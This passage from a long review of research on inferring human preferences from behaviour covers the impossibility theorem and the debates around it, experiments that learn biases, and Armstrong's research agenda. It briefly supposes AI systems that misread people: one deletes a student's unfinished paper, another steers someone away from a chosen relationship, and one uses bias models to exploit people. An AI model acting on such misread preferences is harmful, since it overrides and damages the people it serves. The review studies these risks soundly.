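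Much of this detail also seems to depend on who is judging. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about which choice is rational in standard puzzles about gambling. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. If careful judges can reach different verdicts on the same policy, their verdicts depend on something besides the policy. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. They accept that this is only suggestive.

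Armstrong later summarised the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021). Human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour, or even the full policy, so no one can deduce them from the policy without adding information. In the student's case, describing the policy takes two bits, one for the choice in each state, and specifying whether each choice was a mistake takes two more. The greedy pair doesn't need the two extra bits, because under it no choice is ever a mistake.

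A reader objected that behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people believe or want. That is true, but irrelevant detail does not make up for missing relevant information. Armstrong answered that "people are always fully rational" explains all of that behaviour, and does so more simply than any account that includes biases.

### Whether the right explanation could be the simplest

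Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied in 2019 that the original paper shows the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. Human behaviour is itself very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by storing what the person wants and how the person plans, then applying the planning method to the wants. In that case, every degenerate pair would contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, because degenerate pairs are built from the policy. An AI that tried explanations from shortest to longest would therefore reach the intended pair first.

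Armstrong and Mindermann's results do not rule this out. Their inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair in complexity, but not which pair is simplest. Kokotajlo's point also weakens the information argument. A program always determines more than its output does, yet it need not be longer than the output's shortest description. For example, the one-line program that prints a million nines also determines a method of printing them, without any added length.

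Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one. Unless the second picture can easily be derived from the first, the second file must be larger. The first picture stands for the policy, and the second for the full account of the person's biases. So the intended pair is more complex unless a simple rule derives the biases from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the policy, describing the biases adds no length. Armstrong agreed that this might be true but said the claim needed support.

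Rohin Shah, the lead researcher on the earlier attempt to learn human biases, would be astonished if people actually had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour. If the brain does not separate wants from planning, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for its behaviour to separate them. Kokotajlo did not expect it to either, and thought the simplest account of a human mind would have many components. People would then debate which of them an AI should serve and which it should try to improve on. That debate would depend on philosophy as much as on data, so choosing the simplest explanation would still not be enough to separate preferences from biases.

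Shah also argued that the chance of the right decomposition being the simplest is close to zero, because a great many others must be about as complex. Kokotajlo replied that a search for simplicity does not pick at random. A theory made by adding a twist to an old one is longer than the old one, so the search finds the old one first.

That reply somewhat weakens the result about opposites. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. If negating both parts of the intended pair added ten bits, the intended pair would start out about a thousand times more probable than its negative, so explanations of comparable complexity can have very different probabilities. But the proof does not establish which of the two is shorter. And if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right and the intended pair is, say,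 a thousand bits longer than the greedy one, the same halving makes the intended pair's probability negligible.

#### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also thought that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a planner and a reward function are combined to explain behaviour. This decomposition also has degenerate versions, in which either the laws are a list of everything that happens and the initial conditions are empty, or the initial conditions are the list and the laws do nothing. Each version is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of the list. If such versions discredit Occam's razor for preferences, they should also discredit it for physics, where most people trust it.

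The degenerate versions of physics would also do damage. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. A physicist whose laws are just a list of actual events would change the initial conditions, keep the laws, and conclude that everything would have gone on as before.

Armstrong's answer was that physicists mainly want to predict. In the study of people, the counterpart of a successful physical theory is the policy, and Armstrong accepts using Occam's razor to find it. Splitting the policy into preferences and rationality is a further step. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, but someone with the same resources who wanted to know what people prefer would still have to decide how to split the policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two physical theories that make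 identical predictions. No data will ever change the odds between them, but this does not matter in practice because either will do for making predictions. Data also cannot change the odds between two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, but in that case the choice does matter, as the five versions of the student show.

Shah agreed that prediction is the easy part and conceded some of Kokotajlo's point about "what if" questions. Simply searching for the simplest laws and initial conditions probably would not yield laws that could answer them. If it did, Shah thought, it would be because the universe runs on simple laws that work the same way whatever the starting point. Another participant pointed out that the laws of physics act at every moment, so physicists see them turn a great many states into later states, whereas a person's planner acts on one reward function, which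 nobody can see, and produces one policy. The parallel with physics is therefore weaker than it looks, and it does not show that Occam's razor works for preferences.

#### What people say about themselves

People also talk about their preferences and errors. Someone watching television may say that they would be exercising if they were more rational. Another reader suggested that an explanation should have to fit such statements, which would exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that a statement is an action like any other, and that an observer needs some assumption to decide whether it is true.

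Formally, the policy already includes everything the student would say. If the student says after each late paper that they should have started earlier, then under the greedy pair, saying so is just one more thing the student wanted to do. To count it as a confession of error, an AI has to assume that people who say such things usually mean them. Almost everyone makes this modest assumption, but it does not come from the record of behaviour.

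### Whether having a preference is a fact about a person

A commenter using the name Veedrac, responding to Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, doubted that the mathematics applies to real people. Veedrac described a simple chess program that looks for the move with the highest score, and a second program that negates the scores and looks for the lowest. If the second program runs on hardware that uses the opposite convention for plus and minus, the same wires are active in the same pattern as in the first. Veedrac concluded that the difference between a rational player and a perfectly anti-rational one is in our description of the machine, not in the machine itself.

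Armstrong would agree so far, but Veedrac further concluded that equally simple descriptions need not correspond to equally simple physical things. A program that goes downhill on a map of heights is about as simple as one that goes uphill on the same map with its numbers reversed. But a system that physically moves down an actual mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs an inverted mountain. Similarly, if misery is bad in itself, and people avoid it for that reason, then a person who competently seeks good experiences may be a simpler physical object than one who seeks bad experiences and always fails.

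Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. The idea builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. This is a good way to predict a chess opponent but a bad way to predict a planet. Armstrong's preference stance is instead meant for finding out what someone wants in order to satisfy it, and it does not assume that the person is rational.

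On this view, the intended pair seems obvious to people because of how they evolved. People understand one another by using their own minds as a model, and because human minds are alike, they mostly arrive at the same interpretation. For an AI without this ability, the same pair is long and arbitrary. Armstrong compares this to lightning, which people once found simpler to explain by Thor's anger than by electromagnetism, although an angry god is far harder to specify in full. He writes that a superintelligent AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that people are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

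Veedrac found this hard to accept and offered an analogy with temperature. A scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither convention is more plausible, so an instruction to maximise the number might heat a room or freeze it. Yet some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the formal reward function may be an arbitrary way of representing a real fact, that people like some things and dislike others. Armstrong still denied that a generic outside observer would find any particular preferences in us, but thought it was enough that we can find them in ourselves and one another.

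Veedrac and Armstrong disagree about what an AI is missing. On Veedrac's view, it lacks knowledge of what misery and happiness are like, a fact it could in principle learn, while on Armstrong's view it lacks an interpretation, which somebody has to supply. Behaviour is insufficient on either view, because the same actions fit a scale from misery to happiness and the reverse of that scale. An AI that has only the policy therefore cannot tell which direction is correct, even if one of them is.

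### How much an AI would need to be told

These exchanges do not undermine Theorem 1, the regret bound or the existence of simple degenerate pairs. The conjecture that the intended pair is far more complex is still unproved, and the case for it rests largely on doubt that human minds contain anything like a separate reward function. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, a search for simplicity might find the right preferences, though nobody in the exchange, including Kokotajlo, expected that.

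In an interview about the attempt to learn biases, Shah told Filan (2020) that the team had tried training a planner and a reward function together only to match simulated human behaviour. Together the two produced the right behaviour, but when the researchers optimised the learned reward function, it earned roughly zero on average, about what a random reward function would have earned. Shah also remarked that neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, which makes the experiment a rough test of Occam's razor. It does not bear directly on the conjecture, because training a small network on toy problems is very different from searching through all programs.

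Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs by name. But almost-degenerate pairs would then take their place, and excluding all of those as well would amount to defining the intended pair by hand.

People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that an AI would need only a few of these and could work out the rest from enough data. Their theorems do not show how few it would need, or whether an assumption as weak as "people are usually not far from rational" would be enough.

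## Learning a person's biases from data

The impossibility theorem allows any planner, including one that ignores what the person wants. Researchers who restrict the planner can learn something about preferences from behaviour, but their conclusions may be badly wrong if the restriction does not fit the person.

### Writing one bias into the model

The simplest restriction is to name a bias in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with hyperbolic discounting, in which even a short wait takes away much of a reward's value. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these feel like $3.44 and $3.23, but when the thirtieth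 day comes, they take the $100.

A naive discounter does not foresee the change of mind, while a sophisticated one does. In the paper's example, Alice is naive. She sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumed only random error would probably conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that instead compares many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates how well each would explain the walk.

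In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. Neither figure is far above half, and agreement with human judges does not prove that the program is right. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard.

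The method can learn this much because its list of possible people is short. Everyone on the list pursues what they value, however imperfectly, so the program never has to test whether a person always aims for the opposite.

The list may also leave out the person's real error. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that tries to explain the student's lateness by hyperbolic discounting, which gives great weight to immediate pleasures. The AI might therefore infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

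### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn a person's bias instead of assuming one. They simulated people moving around 14×14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned optimally and five had biases: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, and overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead. Six more were copies of these with random errors added. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations.

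The learner was a neural network whose structure imitated planning. It took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. When the researchers knew the rewards, they could adjust the network until it behaved like the demonstrator. Once they had a trained network, they could hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matched the demonstrator's.

The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. This alone does not get round the impossibility theorem, so they added one of two further assumptions:

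- They know the rewards on some grids. Algorithm 1 learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards for the other 1,000.
- The person is close to optimal. Algorithm 2 first trains the network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal agent, then adjusts both planner and rewards to fit the 8,000 real ones.

The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward this earned. They also measured how well each method predicted the person's moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

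| Column | Planner | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Network imitating an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Boltzmann | Network imitating a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 1 | Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Coord w/ init | Starts near optimal, then alternates between adjusting planner and rewards | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.8% |
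| Joint w/ init | Starts near optimal, then adjusts both together | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Coord w/o init | Alternates, without the near-optimal start | −3.9% | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Joint w/o init | Adjusts both together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| VI | Exact planner, assuming an optimal person | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The paper's main text describes Algorithm 2 as adjusting the planner and rewards together, but the 86.2 per cent it reports for that algorithm matches the figure in the "Coord w/ init" column.

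Learning the bias helped most when a person had both a discounting bias and random errors. For the naive discounter with random errors, Algorithm 1 earned 98.5 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 77.3 per cent for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality and 52.8 per cent for the one that assumed optimality. Without random errors, assuming optimality sometimes worked better than learning. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an AI can do nearly as well as possible in this task by going to the best square and staying there, so it only needs to see where the person ends up.

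### Accurate predictions from a useless reward function

The methods that did not start near optimal earned almost no reward, as Shah recalled in the interview with Filan. Yet one of them, "Joint w/o init", predicted the optimal person's moves better than any other method. It got 72.4 per cent right, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that did start near optimal. For the naive discounter, it got 71.1 per cent right, compared with 61.8 per cent for that version.

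This is an example of the problem described by the impossibility theorem. Training requires only that the planner and the rewards together reproduce the behaviour, so the rewards can indicate the person's goal in any way the learned planner can interpret, including by giving it a low number instead of a high one. The learned rewards evidently contained information about goals, since the system could predict moves around walls it had never seen, but they were no use to an optimal planner. The near-optimal start prevents this by making high numbers mean "worth going to" from the beginning.

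Oddly, "Joint w/o init" has the same reward score, 2.6 per cent, for all twelve simulated people, so it would be unwise to rely on that column alone. But the scores for "Coord w/o init" vary between −8.7 and −0.8 per cent.

For the optimal person, the exact planner did the opposite, getting nearly all of the reward but predicting only a quarter of the moves. A developer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have picked one whose rewards were useless. With real people, predictions are much easier to check than rewards, because nobody has a list of a person's true rewards.

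The design of the task also helped the near-optimal start. Rewards were attached to squares rather than moves, so no reward function could simply reward whatever the person did, as in the greedy explanation of the student.

The assumptions are harder to defend for real people. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Known rewards raise another problem. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ask how the experimenters found out what their subjects wanted. If the experimenters got it wrong, the AI would learn a wrong account of people's biases, and the experimenters might never notice.

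### The cost of a learned planner

Shah and colleagues measured how much reward is lost because a neural network only approximates planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 per cent. The exact planner also beat the learned ones on all five biased people who made no random errors, even though it wrongly treated them as optimal. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases.

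Their averages make that conclusion look too strong. The exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent when random errors were added to the optimal person's moves. It averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve people, well below Algorithm 1 and both versions that started near optimal.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later removed the planner altogether in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They also start with behaviour whose rewards they know, but they train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises the task from a set of demonstrations, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The method came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks, where demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad. They proved that with enough data it does as well as the demonstrations allow,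 provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. The method still needs somebody to know the rewards in the training examples.

Algorithm 1 learns about biases first and uses them to find preferences, which is the order Gorman and Armstrong advise against. The newer method never produces a separate model of how a person errs. It must still correct for errors, so the network contains some information about them, but that information is probably harder to use for predicting which offers will trick someone.

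### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Biases can also make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a grid with a large reward beyond a hole and a small reward nearby that a person may or may not value. A rational person makes the detour to the large reward either way, so an observer learns nothing about whether they value the small one. A short-sighted person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if they value it at all. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can therefore learn from this mistake that the person values the small reward.

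Random error can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β equal to 1 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit and 88 per cent if it is better by two, so the frequency of errors shows how strongly they prefer it.

Chan and colleagues tested whether irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, using 20 randomly generated environments and several kinds of simulated irrationality. Given enough data, every kind but one did so in at least one setting. The exception was a bias that distorted the size of gains and losses. In a driving simulation, an AI had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the AI was almost as uncertain as if it were guessing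 blindly among the four. Whether a driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake depended on how much they valued speed, so watching them reduced the AI's uncertainty to about that of a guess between two.

The AI had the correct model of the person's irrationality in these tests. When Chan and colleagues made it assume Boltzmann rationality instead, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But even an AI given the kind of bias without its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did an AI that assumed one form of short-sightedness when the person had another.

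These results imply that an AI learning preferences from behaviour without information about people's biases would misread some of the evidence and fail to use some of the rest. Developers might have one system study both preferences and biases and pass only the preferences to a second system, but the first would still have the information needed to exploit people.

### How small errors in the bias model affect the result

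No model of human error will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. If actions vary continuously, as when someone steers a car, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who fits the assumed model almost perfectly but whose preferences the AI gets badly wrong. They constructed this person by changing behaviour at exactly the actions the AI had observed, and a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in that way by chance.

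They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, and c measures how sharply the likelihood of those choices responds to changes in the inferred reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. The result holds only if behaviour responds to preferences in a regular way. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding to them.

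The limit can be very loose. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.90 for each step of delay, and the model uses 0.91. With five possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, Hong and colleagues' formula gives a limit on D of about 11. But D is only 1.6 when a person always takes the same action and the model picks among the five at random.

Their experiments were more reassuring than this guarantee. The researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then changed the assumed model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this network. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate. This was an easy test, though, because the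 only unknown part of the reward was the position of the pad.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two reward functions. A function that gives 0.01 for an on-time paper is numerically close to one that gives −0.01, but maximising them leads to opposite behaviour. Their measure instead compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies, and ranges from 0 for identical rankings to a maximum of 1.

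By this measure, a wrong β does no harm. Boltzmann choices depend only on β multiplied by the rewards, so a wrong β multiplies every inferred reward by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. But even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce an error of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The planning fallacy involves beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, because the student is wrong about how much work it takes to finish a paper.

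A small error about how much a person discounts the future can become a large error about what they want. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering some state and subtracts 1,000 one step later. For someone who discounts by a factor of 0.90 per step, the later penalty is worth 900 on entry, so the two amounts cancel and have no effect on behaviour. An AI that used 0.91 instead would value the penalty at 910 and calculate a net loss of 10. It could mistake this for a strong dislike of the state, which could swamp a real preference worth 1.

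Hong and colleagues' condition excludes such cases by requiring every change in the reward function to affect behaviour, so the two papers are compatible. Small errors in the bias model are less dangerous when researchers have already narrowed down what a person might want. Skalse and Abate agree that this could help, but the narrower range must still include the person's real preferences. Researchers can easily ensure this for the position of a landing pad, but it is much harder for somebody's values.

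Schwarzer and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Skalse and Abate that assuming Boltzmann rationality, the standard model, leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. The student who sets aside two weeks for nine papers out of ten does not meet this condition.

Even a correct model of a person's biases may not be enough to work out what is best for them. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them. This would apply to people like Alice and Beth even if an AI knew exactly how they discount.

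### Estimating rationality and reward together

Much recent work keeps the Boltzmann formula but no longer treats β as a fixed constant. Horter and colleagues, for example, have a language model judge how far to trust each comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates rationality and reward together from people's choices. Estimating both makes the calculation harder, because a search that improves the fit step by step may stop before it finds the best answer.

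*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate β for each feature of a task. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup and moves it over a laptop. They may not mind the risk, or they may not have thought about it. The robot points out the features that the first demonstrations left unclear and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that the person's attention has changed between the two sets but their preferences have not, so if the second path avoids the laptop, it can treat the first as inattention. The robot learns more this way than by just lowering β, because it gets new evidence about what the person wants.

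People may also still be learning a task while an AI watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can learn which action this person likes best in each state, but not how they rank the others. Stronger guarantees are possible if the learner's errors follow something like the Boltzmann formula. But according to the paper, this formula describes limited human reasoning poorly, because following it requires knowing the exact value of every option.

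### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also narrow the gap between people and the model by bringing people's answers closer to the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their subjects learned the scoring of a delivery game, in which each move loses a point, a coin gains one and reaching the destination gains 50. They then chose the better route in each of a series of pairs of short routes.

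The researchers wanted these choices to follow one of two rules. Under the first, the better route is the one with the higher score so far. Under the second, it is the one from which the vehicle can reach the higher final score. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the destination may be better under the first rule but worse under the second.

They tried three methods: displaying the relevant score beside each route, training people to calculate it, and only rewording the question, for instance to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the rule, and whether an AI that assumed the rule learned better rewards from those choices.

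| Method | Rule | Subjects (method / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, method | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Score displayed | Final score | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Final score | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
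| Training, new game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Final score | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded question | Final score | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Displaying the score is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the true rewards that the AI is trying to learn. Training is practical, but people who learned the final-score rule and then moved to a new game did not follow it more closely than the control group did. They found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the simpler rule, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason the training did not carry over.

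Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better rewards, but their results include an exception. People who trained on the score so far and stayed in the same game followed the rule much more closely than the control group, yet the AI learned worse rewards from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, under which several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. As in Shah and colleagues' experiment, the model fit people's behaviour better but captured what they wanted less accurately.

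The trained subjects also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for the rule based on the final score and 4.2, barely above the midpoint, for the rule based on the score so far. So some subjects were probably giving answers that fitted the model but not their own judgement. The experimenters knew which rewards were right because they had set the scoring themselves, which they could not do for people's own values.

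## Using human judgements of what counts as a bias

A friend who watches the student start yet another paper two weeks before the deadline will conclude that the student wants to finish on time and plans badly. The student's behaviour alone does not support that conclusion, so the friend must also rely on normative assumptions. Researchers have tried to work out what these assumptions are and how to give them to an AI.

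### What people add to behaviour

Armstrong describes how people might make these assumptions in *Is my result wrong*. People have something like an empathy module, which takes in somebody's behaviour and produces an estimate of what that person wants. Since human minds are alike, different people's modules give similar results. If E stands for a module, then

E_friend(student's behaviour) ≈ E_tutor(student's behaviour) ≈ E_student(student's own thoughts)

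A second module uses the estimate to predict what the student will do next. The two modules evolved together, so the predictions usually come true, and the friend takes this as evidence that the estimate was right.

Programmers rely on the same module when they build software. To make a clickbait detector, they collect examples of clickbait, train a neural network on them and adjust it until its results look sensible. They choose the examples and check the results using their own sense that readers will click on such articles without really wanting to read them. In doing so they supply normative assumptions, though they may think of it as debugging. Armstrong sees no harm in this where people agree. But he expects such a detector to do badly in unfamiliar situations, because the empathy module works only in typical ones. For example, he would not rely on it for people who had altered their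 own minds.

One commenter thought the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. Somebody who simulated every particle in a computer could predict everything it did without mentioning a file. To find the files, they would need a definition that links files to particles, though a rough one would do. For values, the commenter suggested assuming that the action a person takes serves their values better than most other actions would.

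That assumption does little to show whether the student who waits with four weeks left and works with one week left wants to work or to avoid work. The student has four possible policies. If the student wants to work, the chosen policy beats one of the other three, ties with one and loses to one. The same is true if the student wants to avoid work. The assumption excludes a student who dislikes everything they do, but it fits best with a student who never makes a mistake.

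People call some influences on a choice biases and not others, even when the influences affect behaviour in the same way. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three things that could raise the price people will pay for chocolates: having just thought about a high number, buying from a polite seller instead of a rude one, and the chocolates tasting good. An AI that saw only the prices would find the same pattern in all three cases. Almost everyone calls the effect of the number a bias, but Armstrong expects almost nobody to call the effect of taste one. He thinks people would disagree about whether the effect of the seller's manners is a bias.

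Besides these shared readings of behaviour, an AI would need to learn people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. It would also need some rule for situations nobody has faced before.

### Six explanations of a chocolate bid

A single auction can show how much such judgements contribute. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone bidding for chocolate. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth. The auctioneer first mentions a random number, which may be high or low, and then offers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". Suppose the bids are as follows:

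| | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk ("sweet") | £2 | £4 |
| Dark ("sour") | £1 | £3 |

Most people would say that milk chocolate is worth £3 to this bidder and dark £2, and that the number pushes each bid up or down by £1. But the bidder may instead enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard, in which case the effect of the number is a preference. Or the bidder may prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at £3 and milk at £2, while the pleasant word "sweet" adds £1 to a bid and the unpleasant word "sour" takes £1 off. The words, like the number, could work through a bias or through real enjoyment. Armstrong counts six combinations, all of which produce the same four bids:

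| | Prefers | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milk | Bias | None |
| 2 | Milk | Preference | None |
| 3 | Dark | Bias | Bias |
| 4 | Dark | Preference | Bias |
| 5 | Dark | Bias | Preference |
| 6 | Dark | Preference | Preference |

If we add the fact that being swayed by a number just heard is a bias, we can rule out explanations 2, 4 and 6. No bid could have distinguished explanation 2 from explanation 1. If we also add that the words make no difference to this bidder, only explanation 1 remains.

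An experiment may seem able to supply the first fact if it lets the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. A bidder who enjoys naming prices close to that number should ask for a low one, to get the enjoyment while paying less. A bidder who knows about the bias should ask for the amount they already meant to bid, which cancels the effect. A bidder who doesn't know about it should pick at random.

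Armstrong replies that the fully rational explanation can be made to fit any of these results. If the bidder asks for the amount they meant to bid, one can say that they also enjoy hearing their own valuation. This sounds contrived only to someone who already assumes that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and either know about the bias or think the number is irrelevant. Armstrong agrees that these assumptions are true of people, but an AI that only observes people does not start with them.

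An earlier model, *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019), distinguishes biases from preferences by how the person thinks. Somebody watches a film scene that shows either a wheel landing on £0.01 or £100, or whether a chocolate bar contains nuts. They then pay £1 or £3 for the bar, depending on what the scene showed. A human's thinking about the chocolate includes the nuts but not the number on the wheel, which marks the nuts as a matter of taste. Armstrong then describes a creature that pays the same prices but thinks about the chocolate in terms of the number and not the nuts. He accepts that for this creature the number is a preference and the nuts are a bias, though he would not call the creature human.

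### Assembling a person's preferences

In 2019, Armstrong published Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for collecting and combining such facts, and explained it in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that people make within a small mental model of a situation. For example, someone going to a film may prefer to take a friend along. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the preference, so it implies little about what they would want in other situations.

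The agenda's central normative assumption is that these inner comparisons are the person's preferences. People may act against them or misreport them, but Armstrong argues that people generally know when they are lying, because what they say differs from what they are thinking.

An AI could bring out partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should have entered the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. That question is already too complicated, because answering it requires people to combine several judgements about the relic and the risk to the firefighters. Long questioning is also more likely to create preferences that were not there before.

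The procedure then combines everything into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. By default, the procedure weights preferences about the world and adds them together. Armstrong thinks this resolves most conflicts, since few human preferences are exact opposites. Preferences about the kind of person one is, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile, so the procedure tries to combine them without losing too much of any one. Preferences about preferences can then change the weights.

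Suppose the student's wish for free evenings has a weight of 3 and the wish to start papers early has a weight of 2. The first wish is stronger, so putting off the paper is not a mistake. If the student also wants to be someone who plans ahead, and this doubles the weight on starting early to 4, the same delay becomes a mistake. In this scheme, what counts as a bias can depend on which preferences the student wants to have.

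The agenda also separates wants from false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the utility function includes happiness and respect. If they are wrong about what the relationship would bring, the AI would steer them away from it. Separating preferences from errors is supposed to have this result, but the person might well feel that the AI was overriding their choice.

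Armstrong does not think that people have utility functions. He wants to construct one because it would be stable, whereas human preferences are contradictory, changeable and easy to manipulate. He considers these problems manageable. The harder problem is that people have no preferences about many situations they have never considered. When an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, for instance, citizens may not know whether to treat this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary politics, which they should put up with until the next election. Armstrong would rather avoid futures so strange that most moral categories become this hard to apply.

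#### Steiner's criticisms

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner, who also works on how an AI could learn human values, liked the plan better than most proposals but thought too many of its parts were designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, then got better results from large models that found their own. Steiner expected the same to happen in value learning.

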